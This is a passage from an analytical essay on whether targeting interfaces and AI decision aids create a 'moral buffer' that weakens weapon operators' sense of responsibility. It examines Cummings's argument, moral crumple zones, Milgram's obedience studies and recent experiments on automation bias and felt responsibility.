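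Ben could argue that it was. Anna would have more trouble, because she thought the label was probably wrong. She might still escape conviction for a war crime, since doubt falls short of knowledge, and Scharf and Bazzy note that recklessness is usually not enough for many international crimes. She would then be acquitted because of the high standard of proof about what she knew. Her sense that the computer had decided would not have made the computer responsible.

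The threshold for liability is lower for commanders, who can be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate", so that those in charge would have to look for evidence of its errors and could not accept its recommendations blindly. They would count some developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders for this purpose. If courts agreed, many people would have more legal responsibility without necessarily feeling more responsible.

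The proposal isn't current law, and the analogy is strained. A commander normally answers for a subordinate's crime, but software cannot commit a crime because, as Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge, it has no intent. They also concede that it's hard to say what a commander should have known about a system whose workings nobody can follow.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the public and the press can blame an accident on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while in a moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

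One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", even though it also found systemic problems. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

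Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots responded badly, and American news reports concentrated on them. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but those on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

Not every accident with a computer produces a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The public also heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

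A moral buffer makes operators feel less responsible, whereas a moral crumple zone makes other people hold them more responsible than their control over the system warrants. Both can happen to Anna. Suppose she had limited time, nobody had told her how often the software made mistakes, and a fair judge would assign her a fifth of the blame for the strike. When she clicked, she felt no responsibility for it. A week later, the press published photographs of the shelter, the software's maker announced that its product had worked as designed, and everyone put all the blame on her.

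The approval button contributes to both errors. Anna saw it as a formality, so pressing it did not make her feel responsible. Everyone else takes the record that she pressed it as proof that a human made the decision.

How much control the operator had also matters. With an hour to study the video and full authority to refuse, she would deserve most of the blame, and there would be no moral crumple zone. If she could not have stopped the attack at all, she would be right to feel that the decision was not hers, and calling that feeling a moral buffer would be misleading.

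### The operator who is not troubled

Some operators see the effects of their strikes in detail. For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) interviewed 72 members of the British Reaper drone community and watched missile strikes as they happened. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and seeing him play with his children. After a strike, the crew kept watching to see the family's reaction when the body arrived. Lee found that high-definition video increased the crews' mental and emotional involvement, and that crews regularly refused shots that might kill civilians.

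A pilot may watch a strike and its aftermath, consider the strike right, and sleep well. He knows whom he killed and that he did it. Although he is not upset, he has no moral buffer by Cummings's definition, because nothing separates him from the act or its consequences.

Bandura might still call him morally disengaged. In his article on robotic war, Bandura writes that drone pilots were not distraught over killing combatants when they had a moral justification, though video of dead women and children haunted them. He attributes this to moral disengagement being selective. Lee objects that some moral comparisons are legitimate. He quotes a drone crew member who called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against", because they executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women and girls.

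In his reply, *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), Bandura classified this remark as treating the enemy as subhuman. Judging by the quotation alone, that seems wrong, because the man's reason was what the fighters had done, and one can hold that only against human beings. Bandura also argued that soldiers can be morally engaged in their mission while disengaging from the killing it requires. No doubt some are. But if having a good reason to feel calm about a killing counts as a sign of disengagement, it is hard to see how anyone could show that he had a clear conscience.

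People also act against their general moral principles without disengaging morally. *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (Dahl and Waltzer, 2018) discusses Edward Snowden's decision to disclose American secrets, a dilemma on which people disagree, and notes that someone can break a promise and still believe that people should keep promises. Likewise, the pilot may believe that killing is generally wrong but have concluded, after thinking about it, that this killing was not wrong.

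Distress is a poor measure of a moral buffer. Bandura reports that nearly half of American drone operators experienced high levels of stress. The Air Force attributed the stress to workload, but Bandura thought a more likely cause was that operators saw the people they killed. Even if he is right, a person can be horrified by a death on a screen and still think of it as somebody else's decision.

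### An interface, a state of mind or an excuse

Cummings uses the term in several ways. She applies it to the interface itself, which "may become a moral buffer", and to a state of mind, a form of psychological distancing. She also illustrates it with what people might say afterwards, for example that they were only following the computer's recommendations.

An interface creates a moral buffer only if it changes how the operator feels. The buffer can't be a fixed property of the interface if the same screen affects people differently, and the video that absorbed Lee's crews might not absorb someone else. The operator's state of mind alone isn't enough either, since a man who never cares whom he hurts feels just as little with a screen as without one.

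Operators' later excuses are weak evidence of how they felt when they acted. Ben thought he was making the decision when he approved the target, but with an inquiry coming he may well say that the computer made it. Anna, who did feel that the computer was deciding, may keep quiet because she knows how it would sound. Bandura cites Nazi prison commandants who claimed that they were simply carrying out orders, but they had a strong reason to say this whatever they had felt at the time.

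A moral buffer is most usefully understood as an effect of an interface on a particular person. It exists if someone using the interface grasps less of the harm, or sees it less as his own doing, than he would under another arrangement. A claim that a buffer exists must therefore specify the other arrangement. A Tomahawk operator could not redirect a missile without an interface, so it makes sense to compare his interface with a different display, or with the same display with no recommendation. The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. A drone pilot watching video is more distant from the person he kills than a soldier with a bayonet, but probably less distant than an artillery crew firing at coordinates.

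## The argument that interfaces weaken accountability

Cummings spreads her argument for the moral buffer over several pages of her 2006 article, among examples and advice to designers. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting through a remote interface removes the cues that make harm felt.
2. People treat computers as agents that share responsibility.
3. People come to treat a system that is usually right as a legitimate authority.
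4. People who feel less responsible decide with less care.

Conclusion: an interface to a lethal system can make killing easier to decide on.

Cummings claims only that "the possibility exists", so the premises need to be true of only some operators, but they must all be true of the same ones. If the people who blame computers aren't the people who decide carelessly, the blaming doesn't explain the carelessness.

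The claims about agents and authority give reason to expect that an operator will feel less responsible, which, according to the last premise, leads to worse decisions. The claim about cues leads to the conclusion more directly, because people who do not feel a harm may be less reluctant to cause it.

### Cues that make harm felt

Cummings took this premise from the psychologist Stanley Milgram and from Dave Grossman, a former army officer who writes about killing in war. In Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes on a memory test. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70 percent of the volunteers refused when the learner was in sight, against 35 percent when he was out of sight. The 70 percent seems to come from a different condition, in which the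 volunteer had to physically force the learner to take the shock. Miller (2014) gives a refusal rate of 70 percent for that condition, 60 percent when both were in the same room, 37.5 percent when the learner was in another room but the volunteer could hear his voice, and 34 percent when the learner was in another room and could not be heard. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, also shows 40 percent obeying in the same room, so sharing a room added about 25 percentage points to the refusals, not the 35 that Cummings's figures imply. Milgram thought a distant victim gives few cues that arouse empathy, and that a bombardier's knowledge of the suffering he causes is therefore "divested of affect". Grossman applied the same idea to war, charting resistance to killing as falling with distance, from hand-to-hand combat to bombing and artillery.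 He reported virtually no refusals to fire from far away. He also thought video screens and thermal sights add a "mechanical" distance of their own.

Grossman's evidence is disputed. The axes of his chart have no numbers, only labels running from "close" to "far" and from "low" to "high". He relied on S. L. A. Marshall, an army historian who claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, notes "very sharp criticisms" of Marshall's methods but thinks that other battles support his general finding. Some of that support is weak. At Wissembourg in 1870, French soldiers fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them, about one hit for every 119 rounds. The French may have missed on purpose, but frightened men firing at moving targets also miss often. After the battle of Gettysburg,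 90 percent of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the field were still loaded, some several times over. Grossman saw this as reluctance to kill, but soldiers killed or wounded just after reloading would also have left loaded muskets behind.

Sharkey names two obstacles that soldiers face, fear of being killed and resistance to killing, and distance reduces both. An artilleryman may kill more readily than a soldier with a bayonet simply because he is less afraid of being killed. Grossman's curve cannot separate distance's effect on fear from its effect on resistance to killing.

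Milgram's volunteers were never in danger, so fear of this kind cannot explain his results. But his method was weak in another way, because he did not randomly assign people to conditions, as Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority* points out. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb makes a related objection in Medical Xpress (2024), that Milgram compared separate experiments run at different times. Something other than distance may have differed between them, so Grzyb and his colleagues designed a single experiment to address this.

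There is also evidence that cues often fail to stop people. Another Macmillan textbook draws on the historian Christopher Browning's account of a German police unit in the Second World War. The commander gave his men a chance to refuse, and only about a dozen took it at once. Within 17 hours the other 485 had killed 1,500 women, children and old people, shooting them in the back of the head. They heard the victims plead. About 20 percent of the men eventually dissented, by missing deliberately or slipping away. The massacre is still compatible with Cummings's premise that cues make harm felt, because the premise doesn't imply that everyone who feels it will stop.

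A bigger problem for her argument is that Milgram varied the distance to the victim but not the interface. Every volunteer used the same panel of switches, including those who sat in the same room as the learner. The results are evidence about missing cues, but they do not show that a screen removes cues. Some screens supply a great many, as Lee found with British drone crews.

Cummings can answer this by limiting the premise to displays that show little of the people at the other end, such as a map with marks on it. One of Milgram's results, which she doesn't mention, supports this narrower premise. In a pilot study where the learner was silent in another room, obedience was 100 percent, according to Macmillan's table. When the learner pounded on the wall, obedience fell to 65 percent. A pilot study is weak evidence, but if pounding on a wall can make about a third of people stop, the silence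 of a mark on a map may matter a lot. The premise is then plausible for some interfaces and false for others, and the conclusion must be limited in the same way.

### Computers as agents

Cummings suggests that people may assign moral agency to a computer "without consciously recognizing it". She cites research on the human tendency to anthropomorphise computers, and on pilots who ask "Why did it do that?" about their cockpit automation, especially when it does a lot but gives them little feedback. Neither is really about responsibility, and people can ask the same question about a car without holding it morally responsible.

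Her most direct evidence comes from Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*. To find out whether people who "blame the computer" mean it literally, they interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for 90 minutes each. They had tried to recruit as many women, but too few were taking the subject. The students judged two cases of computer error. In one, a radiation treatment system gives a cancer patient an overdose. In the other, a system that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker. Each case came in three versions, with no human involved, with a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, or with an expert in charge such as the attending physician.

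Most students thought of computers as agents in some sense. Some 79 percent said computers can make decisions, 45 percent said they can have intentions, and 83 percent said at least one of these. Far fewer, an average of 21 percent (about six students), consistently held the computer responsible for the error.

Cummings writes that the results suggest "these educated individuals" hold computers at least partially responsible for error. Friedman and Millett had written that "some" computer literate individuals do. Omitting "some" makes the finding sound broader than it was, because roughly four in five students did not consistently blame the computer.

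It is also unclear what the six students meant by blaming the computer. When students blamed people, 80 percent of their reasons were that the person had failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example by being negligent. When they blamed the computer, 96 percent of their reasons were that it was part of the events that led to the harm. Someone could blame a worn brake cable for a crash for the same reason without thinking the cable did anything wrong. Every student who said computers make decisions also said these differ from human decisions.

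The main weakness of the study as support for Cummings's argument is that the students judged other people's cases. A student who blames the machine for what happened in a hospital may still feel fully responsible for his own actions. Blaming the computer also doesn't have to reduce the blame on anyone else. If two people carry a heavy stone onto a bridge and drop it on a passing car, neither is less to blame because the other helped. The published results do not show whether students who blamed the computer blamed the operator any less. Putting a physician in charge made no significant difference to how students blamed the computer, but so few blamed it that the study could easily have missed a difference.

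Cummings also draws on Batya Friedman's work with Peter Kahn. Their 1992 essay, which Weckert (2007), in *Computer Ethics*, reprinted, argues that computers cannot be moral agents at all. It starts with a hiker whom a falling boulder kills. If the ground shifted and the boulder rolled, nobody is responsible. If someone pushed it because he wanted the hiker dead, that person is. The difference is that the killer had beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call intentional states. The essay then argues in three steps:

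- Only something with intentional states can be a moral agent.
- Human intentional states really do cause what people do, and there is no good reason to dismiss them as a by-product.
- Computers, as anyone can now conceive of them, cannot have such states.

The last step of the essay's argument relies on the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rule book. The man's answers might be perfect, but he would not understand them, and Searle thought computers are in the same position. Many philosophers reject this argument. Cummings does not need to settle the dispute, because even if a computer did have intentions, the operator would still have approved its target.

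Friedman and Kahn's essay supports Cummings's premise less than it may seem to. They argue that people would be mistaken to treat computers as moral agents, but this doesn't establish how often people make that mistake. They describe two ways in which design could encourage it. A system can reduce its users to mechanical roles in which they lose the sense of acting for themselves, or it can imitate an agent. They add that users who have lost this sense "may consider themselves to be largely unaccountable". Cummings quotes this conjecture, but Friedman and Kahn acknowledge that there is little research on how design could prevent the problem.

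One of their examples resembles a weapon operator's situation. In a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, operators were helped by an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules. Although they had learned about its limits beforehand, they expected it to "know" about cooling system failures even though nobody had given it that information. So people can credit a machine with more understanding than it has. The example doesn't address whether they also hand it some of the responsibility.

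An operator who feels less responsible may also sometimes be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the question of whether humans can or should still be held responsible for what computers do as they become more complex and autonomous. In any case where humans can't or shouldn't be, the operator is right to feel less responsible.

The best defence of the premise is that it only has to be true of some operators. A fifth of the students blamed the computer, even though they knew how computers work and had time to think. People who know less about software and have a minute to decide might well blame it more often, though that is a guess. Even a fifth would be a worrying share of the people who approve strikes.

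### Trust and authority

A legitimate authority is someone whose instructions people follow because they think he is entitled to give them. In Milgram's laboratory, this was the experimenter, who eventually told reluctant volunteers, "You have no other choice, you must go on", according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. Cummings thinks a computer could gain similar authority by being right repeatedly, as she imagined happening with the hospital scoring system APACHE.

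Apart from that example, she relies mainly on Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation. In 1983 he and two co-authors warned that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors, even if they only process information. In 1996 he worried about people "blissfully trusting the technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions". In *Automation*, Sheridan treats the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" as one of many forms of alienation, along with the loss of skills, intimidation by the computer's power and misplaced trust.

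Sheridan knew a lot about how people work with machines, so his worries deserve some weight. But none of these passages includes data on how many operators felt that the machine was in charge, or on what they did as a result. Cummings called the 1996 passage one of the few in the technical literature to connect automation with moral responsibility.

Sheridan (2014) also describes users who sound much less submissive in *Automation as alien*, which revisits his 1980 article on alienation. Users often don't understand what automation is doing, he writes, and "do not quite trust it", although they sometimes expect it to know more than it does. He gives the example of Asiana Flight 214, which hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot had chosen an autopilot mode that began a climb when he wanted to descend. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The automatic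 throttle then switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled the airspeed, and nobody in the cockpit noticed. The crew relied on the automation but hardly deferred to it, since the pilot had just overruled it.

Trust is different from authority. Someone can trust the number on her bathroom scales without thinking the scales have any authority over what she eats. Trust explains why an operator believes a wrong recommendation, which is automation bias. Explaining why an operator approves a target he privately doubts requires something like authority, which can get people to act against their own judgement. A record of being right produces trust, but it is not obvious why it should also produce authority.

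Cummings's main military example also fits the premise badly. She writes that the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had displays that were "confusing and often incorrect", so if the crews treated Patriot as an authority, it was not because the system was usually right. They may not have treated it as an authority at all, since they had only seconds to veto a launch.

Friedman and Kahn better explain where the authority could come from. They argue that once hospital staff normally follow a computer's score, a doctor who challenges the score is challenging the medical community. Similarly, a commander might expect analysts to accept the targets that software proposes, and analysts might have to write a justification only for those they reject. An analyst who doubts a third of the targets may then still pass nearly all of them, in obedience to his commander's authority.

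This version of the premise is much more plausible, but it makes the interface less important, because the commander could require a written reason for accepting a target as well, without changing the display.

### From less responsibility to less care

The argument's last premise is that people consider consequences less when they feel less responsible for them. Cummings assumes this without stating it outright when she writes that smart weapons could allow people to "kill without adequately considering the consequences".

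Her conclusion depends most on this. The rest of the argument is mostly about how an operator sees the victims, the machine and himself, while the conclusion is about what he decides. An operator could feel far away from the people on the map, regard the software as partly responsible, and still reject every target he ought to reject. Milgram did link distance directly to behaviour, because he counted refusals. But his results alone support only the old point that it is easier to harm people from far away, which is as true of a bow and arrow as of a computer.

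The premise also has the least evidence behind it. Cummings cites research by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements of others were less swayed by what they saw first. She also cites the flight simulation in which people who had to account for their performance made fewer automation errors, though their errors could not hurt anyone. Both findings are about accountability, which is not the same as felt responsibility. An employee who knows that her boss will read a report checks the figures twice, whether or not she regards the result as her own doing.

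Cummings cites a third body of research, on "social loafing", people's tendency to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group. She thinks a computer probably becomes another member of the group, so people can offload responsibility onto it. She admits that researchers understood this poorly and that it "deserves significantly more attention". She suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. This might make each of them feel more responsible, but it would also remove colleagues who could catch a mistake.

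One variation of Milgram's experiments would have supported her argument better. When volunteers had no direct responsibility for giving the shock, 92.5 percent obeyed to the end, compared with about 65 percent in the standard version, according to Macmillan's table. Milgram's explanation, according to FORRT, was that people shift from an autonomous state into an "agentic" one, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. An analyst who passes a target on to the next desk is in a somewhat similar position. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feeling less responsible, because these volunteers also contributed less to the harm and may have thought that the shocks would continue without them. It also shows greater obedience, which is not quite the same as taking less care.

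Feeling less can even help people work carefully. Cummings accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, and a surgeon may operate better if she isn't thinking about the patient's children. Cummings could reply that the surgeon, though distant from the suffering, never doubts that she is responsible for the operation. That seems right, but it means that evidence of emotional distance, which is most of what Cummings has, doesn't by itself show that people feel less responsible.

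The premise is more believable if it applies only to optional checks. An operator will confirm the coordinates if the procedure tells him to, however he feels. But he is more likely to open a video he could have skipped, or ask a superior whether the target is worth the deaths, if he thinks of the strike as his own.

### What one would have to observe

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to give operators the same proposed targets, evidence and time to decide, and randomly assign them to different displays and kinds of advice. Some of the targets should be ones that a careful person would reject.

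If the claim about cues is right, operators will refuse less often when the display shows less of the people at the target, even if a written note tells everyone how many people are there. Without the note, operators might refuse less often only because the display withholds information. If the claim about agents is right, operators who receive a recommendation will assign some of the responsibility for their own decision to the computer and take less of it themselves, and they will say so before they learn the result. If the claim about authority is right, once the computer has built up a good record, operators will approve more targets that they privately think are wrong, and not just become more confident in its advice, which would only show trust.

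The last premise is the hardest to support. The evidence would have to show that operators who feel less responsible make fewer optional checks and approve more bad targets, and that restoring their sense of responsibility, without making them answer to anyone, reverses this. The conclusion would not follow if operators felt less responsible but rejected the same targets as before. If they approved more bad targets while feeling as responsible as ever, haste, missing cues or too much trust in the computer would explain the change better than a loss of responsibility.

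## Experiments on responsibility when a machine advises or acts

Psychologists have tested parts of Cummings's argument on students, pilots, cadets and people recruited online. Some asked participants how responsible they felt. Others measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself, and others recorded only participants' decisions. Decisions alone can reveal automation bias but cannot establish a moral buffer.

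### Errors in the simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment with gauges, in which nearly everyone followed wrong advice at least once, included a question about responsibility. Linda Skitka describes the experiment in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

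The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another 6. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, they still did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without the aid.

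Afterwards, the students with the aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have missed more events (r = .44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = .66). This is some evidence for the last premise of Cummings's argument, that people who feel less responsible decide with less care.

But the students answered after the task, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they did. They were also rating responsibility for watching gauges, and people can hand over a task like that and still feel responsible for the result. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (r = .44 and .59), so trust may explain much of the pattern. Skitka does not separate trust from felt responsibility.

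Her table shows negative correlations between students' errors and their estimates of how often the aid had failed. If the labels are right, students who thought it had failed more often made fewer errors, as one would expect if trust was the problem. She seems to read the correlations backwards, calling them "somewhat contradictory" because she takes them to mean that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

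In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. The second person was supposed to help watch the display while doing multiplication problems. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the experiment doesn't support Cummings's suggestion of involving as few people as possible in a decision. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students in training that they must check. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events.

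### Making people answer for their work

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced automation errors. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance.

The pilots' existing sense of accountability did seem to matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots and probably overlaps with that research, reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people check. Conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case making pilots feel more accountable would not make them check more.

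Accountability also helped in a simulated military task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Telling people that they are responsible may do less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring software in which emphasising that the final decision belonged to the user did not reduce automation bias. Rating candidates on several factors instead of giving one overall score did reduce it. The result casts some doubt on using on-screen reminders to counter a moral buffer, although these users may never have had one. Like Ben, they may have thought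 the decision was theirs but believed the software, in which case they needed better information.

### The delivery drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people directly about their responsibility after an accident. They recruited participants online to oversee an autonomous delivery drone and analysed data from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into a critical situation, such as bad weather. A sound signalled the problem, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

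The researchers varied how many of the six actions a participant could select. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and rated similar statements about the system and its developer.

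People who could choose only one action felt significantly less responsible than people who could choose from two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. On the first nine flights they decided faster and more accurately than the others, but the only action they could select was the right one.

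Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between the groups, but their results support this only for the developer. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between people with one action and people with six (p < .01). The researchers don't state the direction of this difference, so it is unclear whether people with one action shifted some of the responsibility to the AI.

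The drone crashed in every group, and people felt less responsible when the screen offered them only one action. This doesn't establish a moral buffer, because they were largely right to feel that way. They had no alternative to select, and rejecting the action would not have saved the drone.

The other groups misjudged their position. On the tenth flight, people with six actions could not have saved the drone either, since all six led to a crash, but they didn't know this and felt more responsible. A screen that offers options that make no difference can therefore make people feel responsible for an accident they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". In a weapon system, a useless extra option could help create a moral crumple zone, because the operator would blame himself and everyone else could point to the choice he had.

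Faas and colleagues also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, but their question can't establish this. Participants may have meant only that the system was part of the cause, which is what most of the students who blamed the computer in Friedman and Millett's interviews meant.

### Approve or reject

An operator who sees one proposed target and can approve or reject it seems to be in the same position as the people who had one action. Those people could also reject the action, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

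In the drone experiment, the drone was already in trouble, and rejecting the only available action did not help it. Rejecting a target, by contrast, normally means that nobody fires and the people in the building live. If rejecting the target does stop the attack, the operator has two meaningful options, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that he will feel less responsible than someone with six.

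However, rejecting a target may achieve much less than this. Another operator might then approve it. The first operator may not have enough information to tell a good target from a bad one, or his commander may not tolerate many rejections. A Patriot operator who vetoes a launch may let a missile hit his own base. In these cases the operator's position is closer to that of people who have only one action available, and if he feels less responsible, he may be right. Whether an operator has a real choice or a pseudo-choice could therefore depend on his unit, even when the screen is the same.

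The experiment also can't show whether people with one action would have caught a bad recommendation, because rejecting the AI's recommendation was never the right choice. They should have accepted it on nine flights, and on the tenth nothing would have helped.

### Cadets and officers in simulated strikes

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested people more like those Cummings was worried about. Thirty-six cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack. Some attacks were clearly justified and some clearly unjustified. In the difficult cases, attacking would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

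In some trials, an AI recommended a decision after the participant had studied the scenario. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They then saw an image of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision on a scale from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

Participants rated their responsibility at 69 on average with the AI and 75 without it (p = .002). This supports the moral buffer more directly than the drone study does, because participants could attack or hold fire in both conditions and felt less responsible when a machine advised them. The difference is small, though, at about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they did. Having 4 seconds instead of 15 lowered the average by another 2 points or so, and by about 3.5 points in the difficult cases. The outcome may also have influenced the ratings, since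 participants saw it before giving them.

The experiment gives no sign that feeling less responsible led to worse decisions. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 percent of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and change their decisions, but they report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected how often people attacked. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 people, judging by the degrees of freedom. An average could also hide bad decisions if the AI led people to attack in some cases and hold fire in others.

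### A machine or a human colleague

The participants in Brussels decided either with an AI or alone. In many military jobs, the alternative to working with an AI is working with another person, and comparing those two arrangements gives a different result.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with either an AI or another human. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story did not reveal who had caused it. Participants rated the person's responsibility on a 100-point scale. In some versions, they had to imagine being that person.

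| Whose responsibility | Mistake | People in the study | With an AI | With another human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own | Discrimination | 302 | 48 | 41 |
| Another person's | Falsification or irresponsible lending | 602 | 66 | 51 |
| Another person's | Filing error | 602 | 65 | 54 |
| One's own | Irresponsible lending | 296 | 59 | 48 |
| Another person's | Discrimination | 601 | 64 | 55 |
| One's own | Discrimination | 601 | 56 | 45 |

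In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human who worked with an AI, even when they were that human. Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. In their account, people see an AI as confined by its instructions and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

This is evidence against Cummings's suggestion that people can shift responsibility onto a computer as if it were another member of the group. These participants assigned less responsibility to the computer than to a colleague. However, they were only imagining the situation, so accepting responsibility for the loan had no consequences for them. A real loan officer facing dismissal might blame the computer more readily.

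The findings are compatible with those from Brussels. A person may feel most responsible when deciding alone, a little less with an AI, and less still with a human colleague. Neither study compared all three situations. If this order is right, replacing an analyst with software could make the remaining operator feel more responsible, while giving software to an operator who used to work alone could make that operator feel less responsible.

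*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) does not quite fit this order. Participants judged decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and health care that appeared to be racially biased. They held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, and advice from a human reduced responsibility by about as much. But these scenarios made it clear who had decided, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately left that ambiguous. The participants were also judging someone else, so the result is better evidence of how the public might treat an operator than of how he would feel.

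### Using a machine to do something wrong

People sometimes know what they want and use a machine to do it for them, which automation bias cannot explain. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

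Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so selfish people may have chosen it more often. The study provides some evidence against this, because people with a prosocial orientation, who would presumably give more, were more likely to involve the AI than people who mainly looked after themselves. A generous person who wanted to keep the money that day may still have turned to the AI, but that would itself suggest that the AI made keeping the money easier.

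Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found something similar with cheating. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments in which more than 8,000 people took part. They cheated more when they could delegate the act to an AI, especially when they could just give it a goal without explaining what to do. Nils Köbis, interviewed in the institute's *Tempted to cheat?*, recommends interfaces that make it "harder to hide behind the machine".

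This research supports the general idea of a moral buffer better than any experiment on wrong recommendations can. However, the participants had something to gain from behaving badly and used the AI to get it, while a weapon operator usually gains nothing personally from hitting the wrong building and rarely chooses whether software is involved. A commander who wants a large number of strikes and gives the software only that goal is more like the participants.

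### The sense of agency

People may not know how responsible they feel, or may not want to admit it. Some researchers therefore measure the sense of agency indirectly, by asking people to estimate the short interval between an action and its effect. They take a shorter estimate to indicate a stronger sense of agency. Few people know which estimate would be socially desirable, so they would find it harder to give that answer.

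Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Berberian and others (2012) as evidence that more autonomous systems reduce people's sense of responsibility. But the experiment's title, *Automation technology and sense of control*, suggests that it studied people's sense of control, which is slightly different. A captain who is asleep when his ship runs aground has no sense of having steered it onto the rocks, but he may still feel entirely responsible. A weaker sense of control could therefore cause a moral buffer, but it does not by itself show that one exists.

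Some research on soldiers' sense of agency involves human orders and no machine. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, volunteers took turns delivering and receiving shocks, which they delivered either by free choice or under orders. Their interval estimates differed between the two situations, and the difference was not the same for junior cadets as for civilian students. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when disobeying an order, even to help someone.

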